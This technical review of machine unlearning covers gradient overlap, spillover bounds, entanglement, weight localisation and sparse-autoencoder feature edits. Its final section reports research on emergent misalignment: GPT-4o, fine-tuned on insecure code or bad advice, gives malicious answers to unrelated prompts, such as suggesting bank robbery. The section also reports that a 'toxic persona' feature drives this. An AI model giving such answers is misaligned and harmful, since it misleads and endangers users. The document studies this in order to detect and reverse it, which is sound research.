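The inner product $g_F\cdot g_D$ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. If the gradients point partly the same way, the step raises the loss on both sets of text. If they are at right angles, the loss on $D$ stays the same to a first approximation. If they point partly in opposite directions, the step slightly lowers the loss on $D$.

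### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model with two parameters has output $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, and a developer wants to change its output at $(1,0)$ by $r$. Gradient descent from the current parameters reaches the smallest change that achieves this, which adds $r$ to $\theta_1$ and leaves $\theta_2$ unchanged. The output at another input of length 1, $(\cos\varphi,\sin\varphi)$, which lies at an angle $\varphi$ to the first, then changes by $r\cos\varphi$, although the developer never trained on it.

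| Angle to the edited input | Change in output |
|---|---|
| 0° | $r$ |
| 30° | $0.87r$ |
| 60° | $0.5r$ |
| 90° | $0$ |
| 120° | $-0.5r$ |

The output at 60° changes by half the size of the edit whether the model learned it from the same source as the edited output or a different one, because the calculation does not involve the model's training history.

In this model the gradient of the output is the input itself. In a neural network the gradient also depends on the current parameters, and the angle between two gradients takes the place of the angle between two inputs. The reason gradients line up is easiest to see in a single layer that multiplies an activation vector $a$ by a weight matrix. For one token, the gradient for that matrix is the outer product of $a$ and an error vector $e$, which records how the loss responds to the layer's output. The inner product of the gradients of two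 tokens is then

$$(e\cdot e')\,(a\cdot a')$$

Two passages interfere at this layer when they produce similar activations and also need similar corrections to the output. This may be why *RepSelect* found that an unlearning update carried over strongly from one fact about capital cities to another, but hardly at all to facts about the chemistry of water. Questions about capitals produce similar activations, and their answers are the same kind of word.

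The gradients of forget and retain examples can point in almost the same direction. In two image classifiers, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) found cosine similarities of 0.990 and 0.999 between them, where 1 means the same direction. A simple gradient step can then hardly raise the loss on one set without raising it on the other. The gradients were nearly at right angles in models that had grokked, meaning that they had abruptly started to do well on new data late in training, after already fitting their training data. Unlearning also did less collateral damage in those models.

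### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that under certain conditions a small edit must change a model's behaviour elsewhere. They edit the model by fine-tuning it on $m$ examples, using gradient descent on the squared difference between the model's outputs and new targets. Let $\theta_0$ and $\hat\theta$ be the parameters before and after the edit, and let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's $k$ outputs at input $x$ with respect to every parameter, taken at $\theta_0$.

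The fine-tuning tangent space $V$ contains every direction in parameter space that is a linear combination of the derivatives at the $m$ edit examples. It has $mk$ dimensions, far fewer than the number of parameters, and the first step of gradient descent lies in $V$.

The population tangent kernel is $K=\mathbb{E}_x[J_x^{T}J_x]$, averaged over the text the developer wants to check for spillover. If the parameters move by a small vector $v$, $v^{T}Kv$ approximates the average squared change in the outputs on that text.

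Tangent-space overlap, $\gamma$, combines the two:

$$\gamma^2=\min_{v\in V,\;\lVert v\rVert=1} v^{T}K\,v$$

$\gamma$ measures how much the least disruptive direction available to the edit changes the model's outputs on the other text. If $\gamma$ is above zero, every direction in the tangent space changes those outputs.

Spillover loss is half the average squared change in the outputs on that text:

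$$\text{Spill}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert f_{\hat\theta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

The theorem gives it a minimum. With the outputs on their original scale,

$$\text{Spill}\;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where $r_0$ is the gap between the model's original outputs on the edit examples and their new targets, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that one unit of parameter movement can change those outputs, and $c$ is a constant. In the two-dimensional example, $V$ is the horizontal axis and $\sigma_{\max}$ is 1. If the other text consists of one input at angle $\varphi$, then $\gamma=|\cos\varphi|$ and the spillover loss is exactly $\tfrac12r^2\cos^2\varphi$, or $0.125r^2$ at 60°.

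The first step of the proof is a lower bound on how far the parameters must move. The outputs on the edit examples must change by $\lVert r_0\rVert$ in total. Near $\theta_0$, moving the parameters by one unit changes these outputs by at most $2\sigma_{\max}$, so the parameters must move by at least $\lVert r_0\rVert/(2\sigma_{\max})$.

For a small enough edit, nearly all of this movement lies inside the tangent space. Each step of gradient descent combines the derivatives at the current parameters, which hardly differ from those at $\theta_0$ as long as the parameters stay close to it. The gap to the targets also shrinks geometrically, so the later steps add little. The part of the movement outside the tangent space grows with the square of $\lVert r_0\rVert$, while the total movement grows in proportion to $\lVert r_0\rVert$.

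Because of the overlap, a movement of length $d$ inside the tangent space changes the outputs on the other text by at least $\gamma d$, measured as a root mean square. Substituting the minimum distance from the first step for $d$ gives the bound for a linear approximation of the model.

The last step bounds the average squared error of that approximation by $\beta^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^4/3$, where $\Delta$ is the total movement and $\beta$ measures how quickly the derivatives change as the parameters move. The main term grows with the square of the movement and this bound grows with its fourth power, so the main term is larger when the edit is small.

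### Why small parameter changes do not prevent spillover

Developers often try to limit side effects by keeping the parameters close to their original values, with a small learning rate, early stopping or a penalty on movement. The theorem applies to these small movements, since its proof needs them to be small. A small movement can still have large side effects if each unit of movement changes the output a lot. Suppose that all inputs in the two-dimensional example are ten times longer. Changing the output at $(10,0)$ by $r$ now takes a movement of only $0.1r$, a tenth as far as before, but the output at an input of length 10 at 60° still changes by $0.5r$.

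Awasthi and colleagues tested a penalty on movement in a small network with one attention layer. The penalty reduced movement substantially, but spillover was still large where the overlap was large. A penalty strong enough to stop the model from reaching the new targets would reduce spillover further, but only by weakening the edit.

Their other experiments also used small models and artificial data. They trained each model on inputs from two groups, A and B, changed the targets for a few inputs from A, fine-tuned on those, and measured how much the outputs on B changed. In one set of tests, the inputs in each group lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the groups shared. With no shared directions, the average squared change on B was 0.0026 for a linear model and 0.0062 for the attention network. With all six shared, it was 0.1555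 and 0.1493, respectively. The measured tangent-space overlap rose with the number of shared directions, as the theory requires.

The theorem has several limits when applied to language model edits. It assumes a squared loss, whereas language models are usually trained on prediction loss, and it assumes that the edit reaches its targets, whereas gradient ascent has no target. It covers only the lazy regime, in which the parameters move so little that the model behaves almost linearly. The bound also weakens as the number of edit examples grows, because $\gamma$ depends on the least disruptive direction in the tangent space, and a larger space is more likely to contain a harmless one. A forget set of thousands of passages could have an overlap $\gamma$ of nearly zero and still cause a lot of spillover, because the edit need not follow the harmless direction.

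Spillover loss is also not measured against a model retrained without the removed data, so it includes any change that a correct removal would cause. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap may explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a language model behave badly on unrelated prompts. However, they ran no experiments on language models and say the idea needs detailed testing.

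### Does distance between texts matter?

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that distance in input space does not predict spillover. Su and colleagues found that the distance between the forget set and another set of passages was the best predictor of damage. These findings seem to contradict each other, but the two studies measured different kinds of distance.

In the experiment behind the first conclusion, groups A and B had the same average, but the inputs in B varied more widely. As their variance increased, they lay further from the edited inputs and spillover grew. Increasing the variance also makes the inputs longer without changing their directions. The theory predicts this result, because the paper's version of the bound for linear regression grows in proportion to the variance of B. In the two-dimensional example, an input at 60° with length 5 is likewise much further from $(1,0)$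 than one at the same angle with length 1, and its output changes by $2.5r$ instead of $0.5r$.

When Awasthi and colleagues varied the directions that A and B shared, inputs with more directions in common showed more spillover. Their results therefore rule out plain distance as an explanation but are compatible with similarity of direction. Text embeddings represent differences in meaning largely through direction, which makes the finding by Su and colleagues less surprising.

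Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, derive a formula that fits both results. They consider a linear regression model and remove one training example $x_f$ by gradient ascent. For a retained example $x_q$, they compare the expected squared error of the edited model with that of a model retrained without $x_f$. The difference is approximately

$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\cdot C$$

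where $C$ does not depend on $x_q$. The inner product $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ grows when the two examples point in similar directions and also when either one is longer. Because the comparison is with a retrained model, the formula measures error and not just change. For neural networks, Dolgova and Stich use the model's internal representation of each example in place of the raw input. When they deleted the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, the digits represented most like a 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

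*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model. After unlearning, the model's answers on retained examples differed more from the original model's when those examples' representations were closer to the forget set's.

Similarity between texts can thus stand in for similarity between gradients when the two are correlated. They were not for the private details in *PrivUn*, where forgetting depended on gradient similarity rather than on who had emailed whom. But in fact-editing experiments by Baser and colleagues, activation similarity predicted side effects better than an older gradient-based score. This may be partly because a fact edit is not a single gradient step, so the gradients before the edit describe only its beginning.

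### Why a retain set repairs only part of the damage

The usual remedy is a retain loss. Dolgova and Stich analyse its effect in logistic regression, a simple classifier, where the developer gives the forget examples random labels and the retained examples their true ones. If the retain set contains all the remaining training data, the edited model ends up matching the retrained model on those examples, but it can still differ on new ones. A new input that lies partly along the directions of the forget examples keeps an error from that part, because no retained example constrains the model there.

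This result holds for a linear model trained to convergence, but it suggests how an edit can look harmless on its retain set and still fail on new, closely related questions, as in the Challenger disaster example. It also suggests that the random labels are one cause of the damage. A retrained model would give the answers that the remaining data supports.

Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the random labels with the predictions of a small network trained only on the retained examples nearest to the forget set. This network approximates the retrained model near the forget set, where a reference matters most. In a test that removed some of the images in a class from a 100-class image classifier, the edited model came substantially closer to the retrained one, especially on images that resembled the removed ones. Nobody seems to have tried the method on overlapping news articles, where the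 retain set would need to include the other accounts.

Another remedy is to remove the conflict between the gradients. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, divide the retained data into examples closely related to the forget set and more remote ones. They first remove the target while protecting only the remote examples, since training on the related ones at the same time produces conflicting gradients. They then restore performance on the related examples, subtracting from each update any part along the gradient of the forget-set loss.

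During the repair, the model began to classify more and more of the forgotten examples correctly, even though the average loss on the forget set stayed steady. Repairing the related examples lowered the loss on the forgotten examples that most resembled them, while the loss on other forgotten examples rose and kept the average level. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the whole distribution of losses. A projection that uses the average gradient of a set protects only the average loss, and a developer who checks only that average will miss changes in the loss on individual examples.

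### Does more sharing cause more spillover?

If damage spreads through shared parameters, an edit that changes more of them should spread further. Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, tested this in an image classifier with 26 classes, each shown in photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings. They aimed to remove the tiger sketches. A model retrained without these sketches still recognised 80.1% of sketched tigers and 96.7% of tigers in the other three styles, because it learned the class from the remaining tiger pictures. The original model, after gradient ascent on the sketches, recognised no tigers in any style. Compared with the retrained model, nearly all of that loss is error, including the loss in the three styles that were not targeted.

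Their own method includes a term that deliberately pushes forgetting towards similar images. They varied how much of the network the edit could change while this term was on. For each setting, the table shows the correlation between a class's visual similarity to tigers and the model's loss of accuracy on that class.

| Trainable part of the network | Correlation | Error on sketched tigers | Accuracy on retained images |
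|---|---|---|---|
| Final layers only | 0.52 | 60.6% | 92.1% |
| Small adapters in the last stage | 0.54 | 66.6% | 89.3% |
| Small adapters in the last two stages | 0.64 | 62.7% | 87.0% |
| All of the last stage | 0.76 | 96.1% | 77.9% |

As more of the shared network became trainable, retained accuracy fell and the damage followed similarity more closely. But the edit that changed the most parameters also removed its target far more thoroughly, so the extra damage may come from a stronger edit. The term that spreads forgetting also complicates the comparison. Switching it off in the last setting lowered the correlation to 0.63 and the error on sketched tigers to 73.6%, but Ahmed and colleagues did not repeat the other settings without it. Much of the correlation also comes from one class, lions, which lost 75% of its accuracy. The experiment shows that forgetting can spread through the shared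 network without that term, but it gives only weak evidence about how the spread depends on the amount of sharing.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, ran a better-controlled test on language models. Entanglement here means the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure in a model. The researchers kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only how the model was trained. They trained six models of 254 million parameters each on the same English Wikipedia text, about 3.7 billion tokens, 3.7% of them from biology articles. They used selective gradient masking, which steers what a model learns from chosen text into a small reserved set of parameters, for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model.

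To check that this had changed the entanglement, they recorded the final-layer activations for 1,024 test passages from each subject. They averaged the activations over each passage's tokens and scaled the result to length 1, which gave one vector per passage. They compared the set of biology vectors with the set for other subjects in three ways. The variance entanglement score compares the spread within the sets with the separation between them. Maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between the sets' average positions after a transformation that also captures differences in shape. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one set would have to move to match the other, averaged over many one-dimensional projections. Biology moved further from the other subjects on all three measures as the share of masked training grew, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%.

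The researchers then removed biology from each model with RMU and two other methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology, concentrating on words that the model predicts confidently, while training on other text. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the other text while pushing the parameters away from their original values. The researchers compared the models by how much the loss on the retained text had risen when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. They used articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which no method had trained on, as a harder test.

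| Method | Cost to retained text in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones | Cost to medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as high | about 4 times as high |
| WDR | about 1.3 times as high | higher, but within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 4 times as high | no clear order |

The direction was the same for all three methods on the retained text. The evidence is strongest for WGA, where the models fell into the same two groups as on the entanglement measures. For WDR, the differences were within the margin of error. WDR never trains against biology text, so entanglement between the two sets of activations may matter less to it. RMU damaged the retained text about a hundred times less than WDR did, so its ratio of 4 compares two very small amounts of damage. Under RMU, the model with 20% masked training also did about as well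 as the least entangled models, which does not fit the pattern.

This is the most direct evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage, but the masked training may have changed other things too, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. The masking concentrates biology in one attention head out of 32 and 64 hidden units out of 4,096 in each layer, so the less entangled models also stored biology more compactly. It also trained the models to handle some other text with those parameters switched off, which could make them less sensitive to damage there. Either effect would reduce the collateral damage from removing biology, and the activations in the final layer would not show which one was responsible. The researchers also trained only one model for each level and repeated only the unlearning, so some of the differences between neighbouring levels could be chance.

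Sharing between biology and medicine also fell, but by less than sharing between biology and the rest. Medical articles contain biology that the masking did not label as such, and the researchers suspect that some of it also moved into the reserved parameters.

### Does it help to know where the knowledge is stored?

If an edit spreads through shared parameters, a developer might limit the damage by changing only the weights that store the target. Several unlearning methods start by locating such weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether this step helps, using TOFU's invented authors and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Three existing methods each selected 10% of the model's value vectors, the vectors that certain layers add to the activations and that many researchers think store facts. The researchers then applied NPO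 to only the selected vectors and scored each edit by the trade-off between forgetting and retention over its whole course, where higher is better. On the larger model, the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525, while randomly chosen vectors scored 0.529. The gap was wider on the smaller model, where random vectors scored 0.582 and the best method scored 0.542.

The methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues controlled where the model stored the facts. They fine-tuned a model on the authors it should remember, using all its parameters, and then taught it the authors to be forgotten while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors. They then unlearned those authors by changing either only the vectors that stored them or a different random 10%. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two scores, knowing the true location made no statistically significant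 difference. With NPO on the larger model, the score was 0.619 with the true location and 0.625 with the random one.

Lee and colleagues also trained the chosen vectors to make each layer's output match that of a model that had never learned the target authors. Training the random vectors worked about as well as training the true ones. A layer's output is a sum of many contributions, so changing one set of vectors can cancel what another set adds. This explains how an edit in the wrong place can succeed, and suggests that no single set of parameters has to change.

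Five repeats per setting were too few to detect a small benefit. More importantly, the vectors known to store the forgotten authors had already been trained on the remembered ones, so changing those vectors could still damage the remembered facts.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) is a testbed that puts the details to be forgotten and the details to be kept in different weights. It inserts invented personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, into language models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. It divides the invented people into six groups, three in the forget set and three in the retain set, and lets each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text continues to train all the weights.

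Boglioni and colleagues then measured how closely each unlearning method's changes matched the weights that held the forget set. A score of 0.5 means the method changed weights indiscriminately, and 1 means a perfect match. In the smaller model, when the target was email addresses, SimNPO scored 0.515, although it made the model forget the addresses almost completely. The other two existing methods were no more precise. A method given the true locations of those weights scored 0.915. It made the model forget the addresses about as thoroughly as SimNPO did, preserved the other people's details, and did less harm to the model's general ability. After further training on unrelated personal details, its model also leaked fewer of the forgotten addresses than any other method's.

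These results may not show a benefit from localisation, because the methods differed in both their objectives and the weights they edited. The method with the true locations used gradient difference, while the others used their own objectives. The main comparison does not include gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size, the control that removed the apparent benefit in the study by Lee and colleagues. The advantage against leaks was also limited to some kinds of data, since SimNPO resisted them equally well for phone numbers and driving licence numbers. Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary models may not store memories in any small set of weights.

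The two studies are easier to reconcile if the benefit of knowing where a fact is stored depends on whether other facts use the same weights. Even when the locations are known exactly, an edit to the forget facts can avoid changing the retain facts' weights only if the two sets are stored in separate weights. Neither study tested this directly, for example by varying how much the weights for the forget and retain facts overlap.

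Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, studied what parts of a network do as well as where they are. Earlier interpretability research had suggested that models recall a fact in two stages. Middle layers look up a subject's properties and add them to the activations, and later parts extract the property that the question asks for. To locate the lookup layers for facts about athletes, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations after each layer and noted where their accuracy at predicting an athlete's sport rose sharply. They then changed the athletes' sports in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, updating only the lookup layers. For comparison, they used causal tracing, which selects the parts of a network that most affect the final answer when their activations are restored or corrupted.

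Editing the lookup layers made the new answers carry over to multiple-choice questions more than 40 percentage points better than editing other locations. After retraining on half of the original facts, models edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20% of the other half, compared with up to 63% for models whose edits were located by causal tracing. Methods that trace effects on the output often did no better than updating the whole model, probably because they select the extraction stage, which many facts share and which a model can bypass when a question has a different format.

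Choosing the right layers did more to make an edit thorough than to limit spillover. On a benchmark of general facts, edits at other locations altered slightly more neighbouring facts than edits to the lookup layers did. When the edit covered every athlete in a sport, most locations performed about equally.

In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Kumaran, Unni and colleagues (2026) found that choosing which weights to edit only by their importance to the target often harmed an image classifier's performance on retained images resembling the forgotten ones. This happened because weights that matter to the target can also matter to similar images. Taking the retained data into account when choosing weights reduced the damage to similar images in all eleven of their settings.

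## Can shared internal features show where an edit will spill over?

If an edit spreads through the internal features that two texts share, a developer could try to list those features before editing. Sparse autoencoders make this possible because people can often name what each of their features responds to, such as earthquakes or reported speech. An edit is likely to cause damage through features that fire on both the target and other text, and experiments that edit models through their features do find this kind of damage. It is much less clear whether counting shared features in advance predicts how much damage an edit will cause.

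### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Let $h$ be the activation vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, write the autoencoder as two steps:

$$f(h)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f(h)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies $h$ by a matrix, adds a constant and applies $\sigma$, a function that turns small and negative results into zero. This gives one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions $v_i$, each scaled by its number. The rebuilt vector never matches exactly, so the full account of an activation includes an error term:

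$$h=\sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(h)$$

Training the autoencoder minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f(h)\rVert_0$, where $\lVert f(h)\rVert_0$ counts the active features and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Training uses no concept labels, so researchers name each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

One widely used autoencoder for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model has about 16,000 features, compared with the 2,304 dimensions of the model's activations. In the version that Farrell and colleagues used, about 59 features are active on a typical token.

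### Comparing two bodies of text

The simplest comparison uses firing rates. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) computes the share of documents in each dataset in which each feature fires, then lists the features with the largest differences. The paper tests this method on film descriptions with known genres and on model-written answers in different tones. The method is meant to find differences, but the same counts can show overlap.

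Suppose a newspaper wants its earthquake reports removed, and a developer uses an autoencoder with five features to compare them with a mixed sample of other text. A feature's mean activation is its average over all passages, counting passages where it does not fire as zero.

| Feature | Fires on target passages | Fires on other passages | Mean activation, target | Mean activation, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
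| Earthquakes | 40% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Japanese place names | 30% | 5% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Railways | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reported speech | 70% | 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Recipes | 0% | 30% | 0 | 1.2 |

A developer could take the three features that fire most often on each side and count how many match. Here only reported speech is on both lists, so one in three matches. That match is of little use, because reported speech has nothing to do with earthquakes.

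Weighting by activation uses all five features. There is no agreed formula for this, but a simple one, with $t_i$ and $o_i$ for the mean activations on the target and on other text, is

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_i\min(t_i,o_i)}{\sum_i\max(t_i,o_i)}=\frac{0.5+0.2+0.6+0.5+0}{2.0+1.2+0.6+0.7+1.2}=\frac{1.8}{5.7}\approx 0.32$$

The result is 1 if the two texts use every feature equally and 0 if they share none.

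If the developer switches off the earthquake feature, the model's activations change on 40% of the target passages and 10% of the others. That rate is four times higher for the target, but with 1,000 target passages and a million others, the edit affects 400 target passages and 100,000 others. A model retrained without the newspaper would still need an earthquake feature for the other text, so if the aim is source removal, the change to those 100,000 passages is error. Switching off the feature for Japanese place names is more selective, with a rate six times higher for the target, but it affects fewer of the target passages.

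These figures show only where an edit acts. How much the model's output changes depends on what later layers do with the feature.

### Editing a model through its features

In 2024, Farrell and colleagues selected features by comparing how often they fired on the WMDP biology papers and on Wikipedia text. They discarded features that fired too often on Wikipedia (more than 1%, for example) and kept those that fired most often on the papers. To make sure the model knew an answer before the edit, they tested only questions it got right under all 24 orderings of the four options.

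As with the natural-selection feature described earlier, the edits worked only when features were clamped to negative values. Setting a feature to zero probably failed because other features and the error term still carried enough of its information. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, changing 10 features added less loss on ordinary web text than changing 20 or 50. At similar levels of forgetting, the feature edits hurt performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but added less loss on web text. The researchers concluded that the edits' side effects were similar to RMU's or larger.

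The natural-selection feature never rose above 10.88 on biology text, so clamping it at around −20 pushes the activation outside the range that ordinary text produces. The edit might therefore work by disrupting the model whenever it detects biology. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the original features as triggers but clamped randomly chosen features instead. On Gemma 2, this removed much less knowledge and did more harm, so the choice of which features to clamp mattered. On the older Gemma model, clamping random features worked just as well, which suggests that the biology features served mainly to detect biology text.

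Muhamed and colleagues built the detector into their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG). They score each feature by its average squared activation and keep those with a high ratio of forget-set score to retain-set score. For each input, they calculate the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires. If this share is above a threshold, they clamp the selected features throughout the input. Otherwise, they leave the model alone. They compared DSG with the earlier methods on the same Gemma 2 model, again using only questions that the original model always got right.

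| Method | Biosecurity questions still correct | Unrelated questions still correct | Conversation quality (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

DSG removed far more of the target knowledge with about the same loss on unrelated questions, but those questions were a mild test. They covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, with no biology. DSG answered about two fewer of the 305 questions correctly, both on ageing, the subject closest to the target. Two questions are too few to prove a pattern, but a detector that reacts to biology would be expected to fail on ageing first.

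The threshold also allows some mistakes by design. Muhamed and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of the retain set, so about one retained passage in twenty still triggers the clamp. The clamp applies to the whole input, so if a prompt joins a dangerous question to a harmless one, the model would probably fail on both, as in the paired-question tests by Thaker and colleagues.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) tests two variants of clamping on the base version of Gemma 2. One raises the activation a feature needs before the clamp applies. The other uses the biology features only as a trigger, then clamps a different feature that an automatic labeller had linked to refusals. This refusal variant cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% under RMU. It also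 lowered accuracy on general questions from 57.1% to 53.5%, while RMU raised it slightly.

The researchers' combined score still ranks the refusal version first, at 0.82 against 0.81. The score multiplies the fraction of general knowledge retained by the fraction of hazardous knowledge lost, so a large enough gain on one can hide a loss on the other. The comparison also favours their method, as they acknowledge. They chose features using harmless biology papers as the contrast, whereas RMU's retain set contained only Wikipedia text, so RMU was not trained specifically to preserve biology knowledge.

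*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) replaces the simple count of active features with a linear classifier, trained on examples to identify which features distinguish forget text from retain text. The autoencoder stays fixed. Developers can trace each of the classifier's decisions to particular features, and they choose the threshold to meet a target rate of false alarms.

### When different targets select the same features

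A single author is a much narrower target than biology. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, tried to remove individual invented authors from TOFU in three models with one to two billion parameters. They rate a feature $q$ for an author $a$ by its selectivity:

$$s_q(a)=\frac{\mu_q(a)}{\mu_q(\text{background})+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_q$ is the feature's average activation, scaled by the length of its direction, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The background consists of general text and the authors to be remembered.

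An ordinary autoencoder found almost no selective features. In the Qwen model, the five best features for an author averaged a score of about 1.9, meaning they were only about twice as active on that author as on everything else. Subtracting them made the model forget the author but also substantially harmed the rest.

Zehavi and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding the largest parts of an activation. The differences between authors are only a small part. After they removed the three strongest background directions from the activations of the forgotten authors, the three strongest directions in what remained had about 329 times less variance than the background ones. A feature that mixes the author with the general style of TOFU biographies therefore adds little to the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

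Their own autoencoder, SCALPEL, is also trained to group paraphrases of facts about the same author and separate them from background text. Its five best features averaged a selectivity of 24.5. During the search for settings, the researchers scored every method by the edited model's probability of correct answers about other authors minus its probability of correct answers about the forgotten ones. The ordinary autoencoder's best scores were 0.07, 0.09 and 0.31 on the three models. SCALPEL reached 0.52 to 0.53 on all three, about the same as RMU.

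Even SCALPEL selected some of the same features for different authors. The researchers picked the five best features for each of ten authors, and forgetting all ten took far fewer than fifty directions. They note that this sharing saves memory, but that removing a feature for one author may also affect another. They did not test whether it does. Some sharing is to be expected, because the objective separates each author from the background but not from the other forgotten authors. The shared features could become a problem if a developer received ten removal requests and granted only one.

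Experiments on image generators provide more direct evidence of harm from shared features. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) removed combinations such as dogs in cartoon style while trying to keep flowers in cartoon style and dogs in other styles. Their autoencoder, trained to keep concepts apart, scored 93.5% at preserving other objects in the erased style, compared with 17.0% for an earlier method with an ordinary autoencoder. When they removed one kind of object at a time, their autoencoder also cut the number of features selected for more than one object to zero.

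This result fits the idea that damage from an edit spreads through shared features, but the study did not vary the amount of sharing alone, because the new autoencoder had a different training objective and encoder. The study also used a different kind of model, so its numbers may not apply to text.

### Does measured overlap predict the damage?

The most useful test for a developer would measure the feature overlap between two corpora, edit the model to remove one of them, and check whether the overlap predicted the loss on the other. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such study. Su and colleagues predicted damage from the texts' wording and the distance between them, while *What Should LLMs Forget* and Wybitul and colleagues compared whole representations. None used autoencoder features.

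Zehavi and colleagues come close to answering this question for single features. They took the fifty pairs of author and feature, removed one feature at a time at varying strengths, and recorded how much the model forgot and retained. On average, removing features with higher selectivity preserved more of the other authors' facts at the same level of forgetting, but individual features often deviated from this pattern. The selectivity score also treats all background text as a single source, so a developer cannot use it to identify which source an edit will damage.

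Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, ran a larger test on four language models, from a 70-million-parameter Pythia to Llama-3.1-8B. For 300 features in each model, Duan added the feature's direction to an activation and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. Duan then used a regression to try to predict this count from statistics that need no intervention. These included how close the feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it fires with others, and how strongly its direction affects the scores for the next word.

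For features left out of the fit, the rank correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma 2 and 0.63 in Llama. A prediction based only on how often the feature fires did much worse. Averaged over several measures of side effects, the full set of statistics gave a correlation 0.19 to 0.45 higher than firing rate alone. Simple firing-rate comparisons therefore missed most of what could be predicted.

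In GPT-2, the best single predictor of side effects was crowding among directions, while in Llama it was the direct effect on next-word scores. Choosing features by their predicted side effects helped in Llama, where features predicted to have fewer side effects disturbed 0.21 later features per unit of effect, against 0.28 for those predicted to have more. In Pythia, the difference was too small to separate from chance.

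Duan's experiment added features, while unlearning suppresses them, and it measured changes in other features, not in the model's answers. Still, it shows that side effects can be partly predicted from the unedited model, and that a developer would have to fit the prediction again for each model.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The best-known case of an edit spreading through a shared feature involves no overlap in subject. In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect car advice answered a request for quick ways to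 make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

Researchers at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. Using 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour, they recorded each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning. They then took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most and added each one's direction to the original model. Ten of these made the model misbehave when added, and reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

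The strongest of the ten features fires mostly on quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many kinds of speaker from its original training data. Raising the feature for a malicious speaker makes bad car advice more likely, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens that feature. Such a speaker also has views on money and power, and the fine-tuned model expresses these when it answers other questions.

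The change in this one feature separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. It also gave an early warning, rising substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the score for misaligned behaviour was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Fine-tuning on only 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned model back to almost normal.

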